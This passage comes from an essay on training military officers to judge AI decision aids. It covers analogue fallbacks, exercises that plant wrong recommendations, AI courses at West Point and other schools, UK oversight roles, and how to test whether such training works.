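Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn planning and intelligence work both with and without AI, and to train against overreliance. Their most practical reason is that a headquarters may lose access to its software in a war and will still need plans. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also call for an "analogue fallback". They want commanders to write down the reasoning behind their decisions and colleagues to challenge it routinely.

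Practising every task by hand would waste a great deal of time. The skills most worth keeping are those a staff would need if the software failed and those it needs to question the software's output in routine use, such as working out what else a building could be used for.

Switching off the aid trains only the first group of skills. To learn to catch its mistakes, officers have to practise with the aid switched on and some of its recommendations deliberately wrong. Airport software does something similar by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then telling screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert to something they might otherwise almost never see. In an exercise, a headquarters could include a school that an old record lists as a military site and see who asks for a recent image. It should never do this in a real operation, because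 the planted target might go unnoticed and be attacked.

### What current courses teach

Every first-year West Point cadet from the Class of 2029 onwards takes AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes CY305, a compulsory course in which cadets do projects with generative AI. Cadets who are not studying engineering can take three further courses that lead from programming through data engineering to building AI models, and West Point also offers an AI minor. The teaching includes law, ethics and critical thinking, but much of the description is about using AI to be more creative and productive.

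The staff college's elective lasts 48 hours, and 130 students took it in its first year. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience of using AI in an operational setting, according to Hauck. They learned how language models work and then built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks, to solve a problem in their next unit. A Zambian officer built one that helps soldiers understand doctrine. The instructors expect nearly three times as many students to leave with such skills next year.

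Students at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, now take four modules on generative AI. At the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, students spent several hours over three days with CamoGPT, Ask Sage and other AI tools. The U.S. Army's *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* quotes a student there who had been unsure about AI but whose thinking "had changed" by the end of the first day. This may be progress if he had underestimated the tools. But a course that only makes officers more enthusiastic could leave their trust less well matched to the tools' reliability than it was before.

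Britain has put more emphasis on oversight. Seventeen defence organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers oversee training, make sure their organisation has procedures for ethical risks, and submit a yearly statement with evidence. They don't test systems or decide on their use in operations. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". If Colonel Hart were British, she couldn't expect her organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer to tell her whether the aid works in her district. She would get more help from the working-level officers the ministry describes, who would pass on guidance within military units and report AI incidents.

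According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the ministry's ethics advisers have noticed that its documents tried to convince people of AI's potential a few years ago, but now need to explain particular products, with their benefits and limitations.

The ministry also has a set of ethics cards for teams that develop AI. One of them, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, describes an aid that recommends tactical decisions. In the card's worst case, a commander follows the aid's advice to launch an urgent strike, the data about civilian movements are wrong, and many people die but the strike fails to achieve its purpose. The card asks how the commander and the developers should share responsibility. It suggests that developers make the aid show its uncertainties and offer alternatives, and that commanders remain ultimately accountable.

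The case would also suit a staff course, although a commander usually gets the finished product and can't redesign it. An instructor could stop the story before the strike and ask the students what they would want to know about the data.

### Whether the training works

None of these descriptions reports a test of whether people are better at judging an aid after the training. Hauck quotes an instructor who says that all the students achieved the learning objectives, but building an agent is a different skill from noticing when one is wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that over half of its organisations have introduced AI ethics guidance and training, but this figure does not measure what anyone learned.

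The West Point experiment can't fill this gap, because the cadets took the test before AI105 began. But their results could serve as a baseline. If West Point gave the same test to cadets who have taken AI105, it would have a first indication of whether the course helps.

A proper trial would randomly assign officers to take a course now or later, and test both groups before the second group takes it. Suppose officers without the course catch 60 percent of wrong recommendations and a good course would raise this to 75 percent. If each officer judges one wrong recommendation, about 150 officers are needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each officer judged several. The test should also include correct recommendations, because officers taught to reject everything would get a perfect score on the wrong ones.
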